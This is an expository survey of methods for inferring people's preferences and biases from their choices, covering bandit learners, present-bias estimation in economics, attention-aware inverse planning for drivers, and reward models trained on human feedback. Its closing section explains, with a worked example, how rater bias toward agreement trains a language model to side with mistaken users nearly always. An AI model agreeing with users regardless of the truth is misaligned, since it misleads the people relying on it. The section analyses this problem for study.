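An observer can also get more information without interfering, by watching a learner who has not yet settled on a choice. How much it learns depends on what it assumes about the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, it can guess that the latest choice is the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these guesses lose at most 1 more in total than the learner's own choices. But the observer may learn nothing about the other options. For example, a commuter who takes bus B every day from the first might find the two buses equally good or find bus A useless.

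A learner who settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour still chooses every option some of the time, so the observer can calculate all the values, up to a constant, from the choice frequencies. Early mistakes affect these frequencies less as more choices accumulate. If β = 1, a commuter who takes bus A 30 per cent of the time has a value gap of 0.85 in favour of bus B. If the commuter instead takes A half the time for the first 100 days and 30 per cent of the time after that, A's overall share after 1,000 days is 32 per cent, which implies a gap of 0.75. After 10,000 days, the share is 30.2 per cent and the implied gap is 0.84. This method works only if the observer knows β and the learner's own estimates converge to the true values.

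*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows how an observer can recover the values of inferior options even from a learner that eventually abandons them, if the observer knows the learning algorithm. One common algorithm adds a bonus of √(2 ln T / n) to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total, where T is the total number of rounds and n is how often the learner has tried the option. When the learner switches between two options, their totals must be about equal. Suppose the learner switches near the end of 1,000 rounds, after 900 tries of bus B and 100 of bus A. The bonuses are 0.12 for B and 0.37 for A, so A's average reward must be about 0.25 lower than B's.

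The timing of the choices is informative here because it depends on the rewards. If a learner tried options at random for a fixed period and then committed to the best one, the observer could identify the best option but not how much better it was than the others. Guo and colleagues also prove that the error in the estimate of an option's value cannot generally shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tried it.

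Neither approach solves the problem of the biased commuter. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, the commuter still comes to prefer bus B, so an observer looking only for the best option would find it. But if the commuter used the bonus algorithm, an observer applying Guo and colleagues' method would infer the recorded gap of 0.18 instead of the true 0.30. A user stuck on an option because of confirmation bias never stops losing reward, which violates the assumptions of both papers. An observer who relied on the latest choice would conclude that this option was the user's favourite.

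### Watching decisions made under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study separate yes-or-no decisions by someone who is no longer learning. For example, an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, given their records and test results. Unnecessary treatment has a loss of c, and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. The expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

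The observer can therefore find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If this is 0.2, the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Clear cases reveal nothing about c, because every doctor would treat a certain heart attack and send a healthy patient home. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

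ln(2/δ) / (density × ε) decisions

where the density measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 740.

The method also works for some imperfect doctors. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, it can recalculate each patient's probability from those two measurements and find the threshold as before. If it doesn't know what the doctor ignores, it may still be able to infer this, but only under an extra technical condition and with many more decisions. If the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, it can't determine c, even with unlimited data.

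In each case, the observer must know how likely a heart attack is given any set of measurements, and the doctor must choose the threshold that minimises expected loss given the information they use. The second assumption rules out a doctor who misjudges risk. Suppose one doctor considers the two mistakes equally bad but perceives a 20 per cent risk as 50 per cent, while another judges risk accurately but considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as the other mistake. Both start to treat at a true risk of 20 per cent. By watching more borderline patients, the observer could locate that threshold more precisely but still couldn't tell which doctor had set it.

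## Estimating present bias from economic choices

Economists who study how people weigh the future face a similar ambiguity. Someone might skip a medical test because they find it very unpleasant or because they give little weight to the future. Economists have tried to separate these explanations in real people, using records of their behavior and experiments in which they chose twice.

### An extra discount on everything later than now

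Most of this work replaces the simulated walker's hyperbolic curve with a simpler one. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a person values a series of rewards as

reward now + β × (δ × reward next period + δ² × reward the period after + ...)

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is an extra reduction that applies equally to everything later than now. This β is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann formula. Present bias means β is below 1.

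*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) illustrates present bias with an example by the economist Richard Thaler. People who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. With a present-bias factor β of 0.4 and a daily discount factor δ of almost exactly 1, two apples tomorrow are worth about 0.8 of an apple today, so people choose the one apple today. When both options are at least a year away, β applies to both, and two apples are worth about 0.8 while one is worth about 0.4, so people choose the two.

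A third number, β̂, is the present bias people expect to have in the future. It equals β for sophisticated people, 1 for naive people, and a value in between for partially naive people.

Economists usually put these numbers into a dynamic discrete choice model, a Markov decision process in which passing tastes make the choices follow the Boltzmann formula. Rawat and Rust show that the Bellman equations of dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning match as well. In both, a smooth formula replaces the maximum:

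V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), summing over all available actions a

The constant σ measures how much tastes vary, so 1/σ does the work of the reliability constant in inverse reinforcement learning.

Machine learning researchers mostly want the reward so they can train machines, while economists mostly want it so they can predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it. Past sales therefore reveal little about what a tax cut would do. Economists estimated what Danish drivers want and used the estimates to calculate that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol would benefit most people, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

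### Why choices alone do not reveal the discount factors

Abbring and colleagues prove that any values of β and δ fit a person's choices, given suitable rewards. The proof works backwards from the last period, when there is no future and the rewards follow directly from the choices. In the period before, the log-odds of each choice equal its immediate reward plus the discounted improvement in the person's prospects. Any β and δ determine the second term, and subtracting it from the log-odds gives the reward. Repeating this step for each earlier period gives rewards that fit every choice exactly. An observer therefore can't infer β and δ from the choices, even if they know that the person is a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounter.

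Economists infer more by adding an exclusion restriction, the assumption that something changes a person's future prospects without changing the reward of acting now. In an invented example with two periods, patients with a sore knee decide this week whether to do tedious exercises, and next week whether to go hiking. Next week, 95 per cent of those whose knee has healed go hiking, as do 63 per cent of the others.

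In this model, the value of next week is minus the logarithm of the share who stay at home, because people who rarely stay at home must have something much better to do. That makes next week worth −ln 0.05 = 3.0 with a healed knee and −ln 0.37 = 1.0 with a sore one, so healing is worth 2.0. For patients with a strain, the exercises raise the chance of healing by 75 percentage points, a gain of 1.5. For patients with a tear, they raise it by 25 points, a gain of 0.5. Suppose that 50 per cent of the strain patients and 35 per cent of the tear patients do the exercises, and call the immediate reward of exercising r:

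strain: ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 = r + βδ × 1.5

tear: ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62 = r + βδ × 0.5

The strain patients' choices alone could come from perfectly patient people who hate the exercises (βδ = 1, r = −1.5) or from very impatient people who hardly mind them (βδ = 0.2, r = −0.3). If the exercises are equally tedious for both injuries, subtracting one equation from the other gives βδ = 0.62, so r = −0.93.

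The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the exercises hurt slightly more with a strain, which lowers r by 0.2 for those patients, the same percentages imply that βδ is 0.82. The observer could not detect the error from the two percentages.

Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that even a correct restriction can leave several possible values of the ordinary discount factor δ, though always a finite number. For example, suppose an action improves a person's prospects by 1 next period and worsens them by 1 the period after, and the person's choices show a net effect of 0.21. Then δ − δ² = 0.21, which is true of both δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.7.

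### Separating β from δ

The knee patients' choices reveal only the product βδ, because next week is the only future period. A product of 0.62 could mean strong present bias (β = 0.62, δ = 1) or none (β = 1, δ = 0.62). Abbring and colleagues show that three periods can be enough to separate β from δ, because a reward two periods away is weighted by βδ², which gives the observer a second equation.

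In practice, the estimates are imprecise. Suppose that a reward next week counts for 0.62 and a reward in two weeks for 0.56. Dividing the second by the first gives δ = 0.90, so β is 0.69. If each measurement could be off by 0.05, β could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.88. Abbring and colleagues find in simulations that data can give a precise estimate of the product of β and δ while leaving each very uncertain, because the two have nearly interchangeable effects in the equations.

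They also apply the method to American households' margarine purchases. A rival brand's price affects whether someone will want to switch later, when habit may make switching harder, but not how much they enjoy the brand they buy today. This gives 3,400 usable pairs of situations, far more than the two the theory requires, but the same imprecision remains.

An earlier analysis of these data, which did not model present bias, estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. At that rate, a reward four weeks away would be worth less than 3 per cent of its immediate value. Shoppers seem more likely to give little thought to the future price of margarine than to care so little about next month. The model cannot represent inattention, so inattention would appear as impatience in its estimates.

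*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) instead uses how people's choices change as the final period approaches, and proves that these changes determine β, δ and the rewards for a sophisticated person. Such a method has to limit how far the rewards can change over time. Otherwise, the theorem that any β and δ can fit the choices would apply again.

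### Mammograms and a faulty proof

*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2015) estimated a model of this kind from women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. The test is unpleasant now and its benefits come later, so present bias could lead women to put it off. Fang and Wang's model also allows for partial naivety, so they had to estimate three discounting parameters, β, β̂ and δ. They argued that enough exclusion restrictions would almost always determine all three, together with the rewards.

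Fang and Wang argued by counting equations. With at least four restrictions, there are more equations than unknowns, and a theorem then implies that almost no conceivable set of data has a solution. But the model did produce the data, so the true values must be a solution, and Fang and Wang concluded that these values are the only solution.

Abbring and Daljord (2019) point out in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that this last step does not follow. The theorem excludes a negligible fraction of conceivable data sets, and every data set the model can produce is among those excluded. The theorem therefore implies nothing about how many solutions real data would have.

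One of their examples has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and three measurements that each equal a₁ + a₂. There are more equations than unknowns, and for almost any three numbers the equations have no solution, because the three would have to be equal. But if the measurements are all 5, the unknowns could be any pair that adds up to 5, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In another example, two measurements each equal a single unknown, so they determine it. Fang and Wang's argument would apply equally to both examples, so it can't distinguish a model that the data determine from one that they never do.

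This criticism invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues think that Fang and Wang's model may well be identifiable, and they cite a proof for partially naive people in a three-period model of demand for insecticide-treated bed nets. But a search for the best-fitting β will return a number even if other values fit equally well. Until someone settles the general case, we can't rule out that a different mixture of impatience, naivety and dislike of the test would explain the same mammography decisions.

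### What the timing of a task reveals

Procrastination isn't necessarily evidence of present bias, because people may have a good reason to wait. Unlike Steinhardt and Evans's Alice, who gained nothing by putting off her paper, someone with a parking fine can wait for a day when paying is convenient. This alone could explain why they leave it until the deadline.

In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) study a person whose cost or benefit from doing a task is drawn each day from the same distribution. They prove that the chance of doing the task, if it is still undone, never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β, δ and β̂. They also prove that any pattern of chances that never falls is consistent with any β and δ, for both sophisticated and fully naive people, under some choice of that distribution.

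A two-day example with invented costs shows why. The penalty for missing the deadline is 10, payable the day after, and δ is 1.

| | Cost on a quarter of days | Cost on another quarter | Cost on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased person (β = 1) | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Present-biased person (β = 0.5) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

On the last day, the unbiased person does the task if it costs less than 10, which happens half the time. On the first day, waiting has an expected cost of 4/4 + 9/4 + 10/2 = 8.25, so they act only if the cost is 4, which happens a quarter of the time. The biased person treats the penalty as only 5 on the last day, so they also act half the time. If they are sophisticated, the expected cost of waiting on the first day feels like 0.5 × (1/4 + 4/4 + 10/2) ≈ 3.1, so they act only at a cost of 1, again a quarter of the time. If they are naive, they wrongly expect to do the task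 the next day even at a cost of 8, so waiting feels like 2.6, but they make the same choice. An observer who saw only when these three people did the task could not tell them apart.

Heidhues and Strack find nearly the same thing with realistic numbers. In their example of a parking fine due within 30 days, an unbiased person and a sophisticated one with β = 0.8 both pay on the last day about 73 per cent of the time if they haven't paid earlier. When their cost distributions differ slightly, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day of the month.

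Researchers can still estimate present bias by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution, but the estimate then depends largely on the shape they assume. Heidhues and Strack simulate an unbiased person with five days to do a task. They give an analyst the exact chance of completion on each day, the true δ, and the correct mean and spread of the daily payoffs, but not the shape of their distribution. The table shows the analyst's estimates under the assumption that the person is naive; assuming sophistication hardly changes them.

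| Assumed shape of the payoffs | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Uniform (the true shape) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

A standard dynamic discrete choice model implies the logistic shape, which here would lead an economist to report substantial present bias in someone who has none. The economist would be unlikely to notice the error from the fit, because the normal and logistic shapes both reproduce the completion rates almost perfectly. More data does not necessarily help. In a variant with a naive person whose true β is 0.9, the estimates moved further from the truth as the analyst observed more days.

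Several deadlines don't seem to solve the problem. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulate a fine that grows by 20 after 20, 40 and 60 days, much like a New York parking ticket. The chance of paying rises before each deadline and drops after it, which gives the observer a more detailed pattern to explain. Yet a person with β = 0.8 and somewhat lower costs still pays at almost the same rate each day as an unbiased person. Unlimited data could separate the two under the assumed cost distribution, but Heffetz and colleagues consider the differences too small to use in practice.

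Heidhues and Strack suggest also asking people each day what they would pay to have someone take over the task. The answers help to estimate β because the benefit of waiting for a convenient day shrinks quickly when few days remain, while the effect of impatience changes more slowly. In their example, five days of answers were of little use, but 20 days narrowed β down well if the analyst already knew δ.

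### Choosing work in advance and again on the day

Experimenters can also look directly for changes of mind. In a common design, which Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger used in 2015, people divide a fixed amount of tedious work between two dates. They decide once in advance and again when the first date arrives. Either decision may be carried out, so people have a reason to make both honestly.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, analyse a simplified version with results roughly like those of that experiment. People plan to do 50 per cent of the work on the first date, but on the day they choose to do only 45 per cent on average. If a share x of the work has a cost of x^γ, and nothing else has changed, the choice on the day satisfies

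(γ − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)) = ln β

With γ = 2, this gives β = 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. With γ = 3, which makes the work's unpleasantness increase faster, it gives β = 0.67.

But people also learn things between the two decisions, and this may change their choices. Imagine someone with no present bias and γ = 2 who knows how unpleasant the work will be on the first date, but not on the second. The work on the second date is equally likely to be half as unpleasant as on the first or one and a half times as unpleasant. In advance, the expected unpleasantness is the same on both dates, so the person plans an even split. On the first date, they learn which case applies and do either 33 or 60 per cent of the work that day. The average is 46.7 per cent, below the planned 50, which looks like present bias.

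Strack and Taubinsky calculate the β that the same data would imply under several assumptions about what people learn:

| What people learn between the two decisions | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How unpleasant the work is on each date, independently | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How unpleasant the later work is | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How unpleasant today's work is | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The same, if a bad day today predicts an even worse one later | 1.53 | 8.17 |
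| The same, if a bad day today carries over only partly | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Every row fits the data exactly. A β of 8.17 would mean that people care about the future eight times as much as the present, which is implausible, but the experiment's data alone can't rule it out. The usual estimates rely on the assumptions in the first row, and the β they give is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true β.

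Strack and Taubinsky apply the same argument to Read and van Leeuwen's snacks. Suppose that on 80 per cent of days a person prefers chocolate to fruit by 1 unit of utility, and on the rest they feel so full that they prefer fruit by 5. A week ahead, the expected utility of chocolate relative to fruit is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the person orders fruit. On the day, they switch to chocolate four times out of five, even though their preferences are consistent. More generally, if a person's options lie along a single scale with one favourite point, choices rule out consistent preferences only when the person ranks two options one way in advance and the opposite way every time on the day. Experiments rarely find this.

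The people in these experiments may still have had present bias. The snack example requires a rare but very strong craving for fruit, which seems less natural than temptation. However, Strack and Taubinsky find that stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in how they revise their choices, so passing circumstances probably matter a great deal.

Researchers have also studied whether people pay for commitments that stop them from changing their minds, on the theory that only someone who expects temptation would want one. Abbring and colleagues consider this evidence promising, but Strack and Taubinsky find that adding it to the two sets of choices does not resolve the ambiguity. Refusing a commitment is also weak evidence against present bias, since Heidhues and Strack prove that nobody in their model would want an earlier deadline, even people who know they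 are biased.

A better design includes something whose value to people doesn't change between the two decisions, such as money that will arrive much later, so that the observer can measure the work against it both times. Strack and Taubinsky think some recent experiments on work come close to this.

*How Soon is Now?* reports an experiment in which people divided money between earlier and later dates. It finds a β of between 0.90 and 0.92, but only when people received same-day payments immediately after the experiment. A study that paid them later in the day could have found no present bias in the same people. The estimate therefore also depends on an assumption about what counts as "now".

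### Whether a consistent person lies beneath the errors

Even a perfect estimate of β would not show whether β is a bias. Economists often assume that the rewards discounted by δ alone are what the person really wants, and that β is a mistake. This assumption favours the plan the person made in advance.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Someone who picks salad for next week and a donut for now has therefore revealed no ranking of the two. An analyst may discard a choice only with evidence, other than the choices themselves, that the person misunderstood the options. In their example, an American pedestrian in London looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car, which doesn't show a preference for being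 hit.

The rule doesn't require analysts to guess at hidden rewards, but it often gives no answer and is hard to apply to temptation. Someone who reaches for a donut usually understands what they are choosing. To discard that choice, an analyst would need evidence of a real misunderstanding, for example that seeing food makes people overestimate how much they will enjoy it.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the attempt to recover what people would want without their errors. They argue that it pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. They imagine a cafeteria customer with unlimited attention and reasoning power, who might still feel more like cake when the cake is at the front of the counter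 and more like fruit when the fruit is. Neither feeling is an error of reasoning, so removing every such error would not necessarily leave a single preference.

The objection applies most directly to models with β and δ, which assume consistent rewards and are then used to estimate the distortion. Bernheim and Rangel can reply that their rule doesn't need such rewards, since it leaves options unranked when choices conflict. In *On the Econ within* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If someone buys a product because they misread the label, the choice they would have made with the right information is better evidence of what is good for them than the purchase, whether or not all their preferences are consistent.

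Hausman's reply works well for misread labels and for the pedestrian in London, because the people involved would agree that they had made a mistake. Present bias is harder to correct this way. At the lunch counter, the donut eater may say that the plan was the mistake, but a week earlier the same person would have said that eating the donut was the mistake.

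## Inferring what a driver fails to notice

Economists struggle partly because they have to estimate rewards and biases from the same choices. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) takes the reward as given and infers only the bias, which is a driver's tendency to overlook certain objects on the road. Shah and colleagues also used known rewards to learn how their demonstrators planned, but only as a step towards inferring unknown rewards. Taking the reward as given is more reasonable for driving than for choosing lunch, because nearly all drivers want to arrive without hitting anything.

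### Planning with a simplified picture

The method builds on a theory of planning from cognitive science. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a simplified picture of a scene, called a construal, which leaves out most of the objects in it. The best construal is the one with the highest value:

value of a construal = reward from acting on it in the real scene − number of objects in it

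The person plans using the simplified picture, but the plan's reward depends on what happens in the full scene. Suppose a driver wants to overtake a car on the highway while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Missing the car in the passing lane could cause a crash, so the best picture includes that car and the one being overtaken. It leaves out the parked car, which saves effort without changing the outcome.

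Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. People might just remember the obstacles they pass, so later mazes had some that were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. The theory still helped predict what people remembered after the researchers accounted for what others remembered from only looking at the maze or following a trail of breadcrumbs through it.

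These experiments are good evidence that people leave out irrelevant objects, but they don't show how people know what is irrelevant. Calculating a construal's value requires knowing what would happen in the full scene, which seems to take the effort that the construal is supposed to save. Ho and colleagues leave this question open. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people build the construal while they are planning and add only a few of the objects.

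### How a bias changes the picture

Banerjee and colleagues add biases to this theory. Someone with long experience of driving in North Dakota may watch for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may ignore it. Each kind of object gets a weight λ, which is positive if the driver tends to notice such objects and negative if the driver tends to overlook them. The driver picks a construal at random at the start of the drive, with probabilities given by

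P(construal) ∝ exp(value of the construal + Σ λ × number of objects of each kind in it)

The first tests take place in DrivingWorld, a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, -10 for hitting a cone and -100 for hitting a parked car. Hitting a parked car also ends the drive, so the driver misses the reward for the goal. On ice, the car slips left or right with probability 0.4.

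In this example, a road has two patches of ice, the first with a cone on either side and the second with a parked car on either side. The table shows the net benefit of noticing each patch, ignoring the small loss from a detour.

| | Ice between cones | Ice between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from overlooking the ice | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 200 = 80 |
| Net benefit of noticing it, no bias | 4 − 1 = 3 | 80 − 1 = 79 |
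| With a moderate bias (λ = −10) | −7 | 69 |
| With a strong bias (λ = −100) | −97 | −21 |

An unbiased driver notices the first patch 95 per cent of the time and the second almost always. The moderately biased driver overlooks the first but notices the second, and the strongly biased driver overlooks both. Banerjee and colleagues find the same pattern for these two weights in their own scenario.

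The model's distinction between a bias and an ordinary limit on attention is partly a convention. An unbiased driver who needs 11 units of effort, instead of 1, to notice any object would behave exactly like a driver with a weight of −10 for every object.

### Working back from the path

The observer knows the rewards and how the driver would plan with any given construal, but sees only the path. To judge a set of weights, it adds up over all construals:

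P(path | λ) = Σ P(path | construal) × P(construal | λ)

It then finds the weights that make the path most probable. Suppose a driver who has noticed the ice would go straight over the first patch 5 per cent of the time, and one who has not would do so 90 per cent of the time. If the driver goes straight, the probability of that choice is about 9 per cent for an unbiased driver and 90 per cent for one with λ = −10. If the driver then steers around the second patch, a weight of −100 becomes very unlikely. Together the two choices suggest a weight between about −79 and −3, and patches with intermediate stakes would narrow the range.

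Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, with weights between −50 and 50, on five drives in each of 25 scenarios. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weight for parked cars was harder to estimate. Driving into a parked car reduces the reward by 200, so a weight in this range hardly affects whether the driver notices a car directly ahead. Noticing a car that is out of the way doesn't change the path. The bias is therefore visible only in intermediate cases, such as when there is a small risk of sliding into a parked car.

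For these simulated drivers, biases that are hard to detect mostly do little harm. This is less reassuring about people, because the model assumes that a driver's attention responds to the true stakes. Real drivers sometimes hit parked cars, which the model could explain only with an extreme weight or as random error.

### Overlooking ice or liking it

Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 drives by a driver who tends to overlook ice (λ = −10) and notice cones (λ = 10). The driver crossed each of two icy gaps between cones about equally often. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver knows about the ice, so it can only attribute the crossings to a taste for ice or to error.

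The researchers gave the algorithm the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, adjust the discount factor, and change the amount of random error. The best fit was still poor. It produced a much more erratic driver who sometimes missed the goal, and who used the first gap but largely avoided the second. A likely reason is that a single bonus can't offset the different risks of slipping at the two gaps. A driver who overlooks the ice sees the gaps as equally good, while one who knows about it has to consider where a slip would lead.

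The researchers picked this scenario to show that inverse reinforcement learning can fail, and attention-aware inference was bound to fit well because the drives were generated from its own model. Inverse reinforcement learning was also limited to a narrow family of rewards. With a separate reward for every action in every square, it could have matched how often the driver took each action, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair does. The demonstration therefore rules out a simple preference for ice, but not every possible reward.

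The inference also depends on ice changing where the driver's moves lead. A cone's only effect in DrivingWorld is to subtract 10 from the reward, so a driver who never notices cones behaves exactly like one who sees them and doesn't mind hitting them. Attention-aware inference takes the penalty as given, so it would classify both drivers as inattentive, while an algorithm that inferred the penalty and assumed full attention would classify both as indifferent to cones.

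### From a grid to recorded traffic

In DrivingWorld, a computer can calculate the exact best plan for every construal. This is impractical in real traffic, where positions and speeds vary continuously. Banerjee and colleagues instead use an existing neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning to drive in a simulator called GPUDrive. To model a driver who overlooks a certain car, they delete that car from the network's input but leave it on the road. The same network can then model every pattern of inattention without retraining.

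In one highway scene, the network drove about as well when it saw only the vehicle it had to pass as when it saw everything. When it saw only a vehicle behind it, it headed straight for its goal and crashed.

The researchers chose ten scenes by hand from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic from the self-driving car company Waymo. Many of the scenes involve merging, giving way or changing lanes. The network controlled one car, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Three weights determined which vehicle the driver noticed:

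- One depends on how far the vehicle lies from the direction in which the driver is heading.
- Another depends on the angle between the two vehicles' directions of travel.
- The last depends on whether the vehicle is getting closer or moving away.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different weights. Each driver completed eight nine-second drives in each of the ten scenes, for a total of 12 minutes. They plot the estimated weights against the true ones and describe the recovery as reliable. When they varied the amount of data from 1.5 to 75 minutes, the error levelled off at around 12 minutes.

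The roads and the planner are far more realistic than in DrivingWorld, but the model of attention is simpler. Each driver notices exactly one other vehicle, so all construals are equally complex, and the trade-off between usefulness and simplicity that is central to Ho and colleagues' theory has no effect. Allowing combinations of vehicles would take much more computation, because a scene with 15 vehicles has 15 single-vehicle construals but 32,768 possible combinations. The researchers needed an hour to evaluate 166 single-vehicle construals across the ten scenes, so at that rate the combinations for one such scene would take about 200 hours. They note that better use of parallel computing would speed this up considerably.

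The 12-minute figure is also optimistic for everyday driving, because it counts only scenes in which other vehicles matter. An hour on an empty road would reveal almost nothing about what a driver overlooks. In real traffic, other drivers would also brake or swerve to avoid an inattentive driver, which could hide some of that driver's mistakes.

### Human drivers with unknown goals

The simulated drivers used the same network and the same formula for attention as the algorithm that inferred their biases, so the experiment shows that the weights affect behaviour enough for an observer to recover them, but not that people's attention works this way. A person who brakes late because of poor skill, or who plans only a few steps ahead like the driver in Chan and colleagues' simulation, could look like one who overlooked the car ahead. People also notice new things as they drive, whereas the model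 fixes the construal at the start. Banerjee and colleagues list construals that change over time and tests on human behaviour among the next steps.

Researchers would not know a human driver's true weights, so they would need another way to check the estimates, and eye movements could provide one. *Active Sensing Shapes Real-World Decision-Making through Dynamic Evidence Accumulation* (2026) analyses real driving together with records of where the drivers looked. Drivers can look at a car without noticing it, but such records are at least evidence separate from the path they drove.

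If the driver's goals are unknown too, the observer again has to infer both the goals and what the driver fails to notice. A driver who cuts in front of another car may have overlooked it or may be in a hurry. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study a similar problem in mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some of the blocks have notches that a person can pass through but may not notice. One simulated person prefers the pink goal but overlooks the notches, and so reaches pink in one of three mazes and settles for yellow in the other two.

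An algorithm that inferred only the reward concluded confidently but wrongly that this person preferred yellow. An algorithm that inferred the reward and the construal together correctly concluded that they preferred pink. Only someone who prefers pink would go to pink in the first maze, and overlooking the notches explains the other two trips. As with Evans and colleagues' walker, one informative choice outweighs two that fit either preference.

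Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge the same paths. Seventy per cent identified this person's preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in three easier cases. The instructions had told them that notches are easy to miss and that everyone picks their preferred colour if they think they can reach it, so they did not have to think of this explanation themselves.

The joint method worked because the first maze had a route to the pink goal that needed no notches. The other two mazes alone would not have shown which colour the person preferred. An observer of drivers would also need situations where the suspected oversight makes no difference. For example, someone who carefully avoids cones on a dry road probably minds hitting them, which makes it more likely that they overlooked the ice when they slid into one. No such comparison works for a driver who never notices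 cones. That driver takes the same path as one who doesn't mind hitting them, although a warning would help the first and only annoy the second.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) argues that an expert's behaviour reflects both a reward and a belief about how the world works, and estimates the two together. Wei and colleagues add an assumption about how accurate the expert's beliefs are. The strength of this assumption would matter a great deal when interpreting drivers. An observer who was too sure that drivers see everything would mistake inattention for a taste for risk, while one who was not sure enough could attribute any reckless driving to inattention.

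## Biased human feedback in the training of language models

A rater comparing a language model's answers may pick one that contains a false claim because they missed the claim, or because they noticed it and did not mind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback treats both cases alike, because it assumes that raters want whatever they consistently choose.

### From comparisons to a reward model

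Developers show raters a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, to predict the raters' choices. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. If the network gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts that the rater picks A 73 per cent of the time. Its loss on that comparison is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater picks A, and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total loss over all comparisons. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for departing far from how it wrote before.

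Armstrong and Mindermann decompose human behavior into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into choices. Developers who train language models on human feedback assume in advance that the planner makes only random errors, modeled as Boltzmann noise, so any consistent bias in the feedback ends up in the reward.

### How a liking for agreement becomes a reward

Suppose users state an opinion and ask whether it is right. Raters value a correct answer at 1 and an incorrect one at 0. They add 1.5 if the answer agrees with the user, a bonus they would not endorse if they noticed it.

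| | Lead of the correct answer | Raters who pick the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
| The user is wrong | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |

A reward of 1 for correctness and 1.5 for agreement fits both percentages exactly, so the reward model learns those rewards. It would learn the same rewards from raters who truly wanted agreement.

Training the language model on this reward can make the problem worse. When the user is wrong, raters prefer the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time, but a model that always gives the higher-scoring answer agrees with mistaken users every time. The penalty for straying from the original model reduces this effect. With the usual form of the penalty, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap in reward / penalty constant). If the model agreed with mistaken users half the time before training, a constant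 of 1 raises that to 62 per cent, and a constant of 0.1 raises it to 99 per cent.

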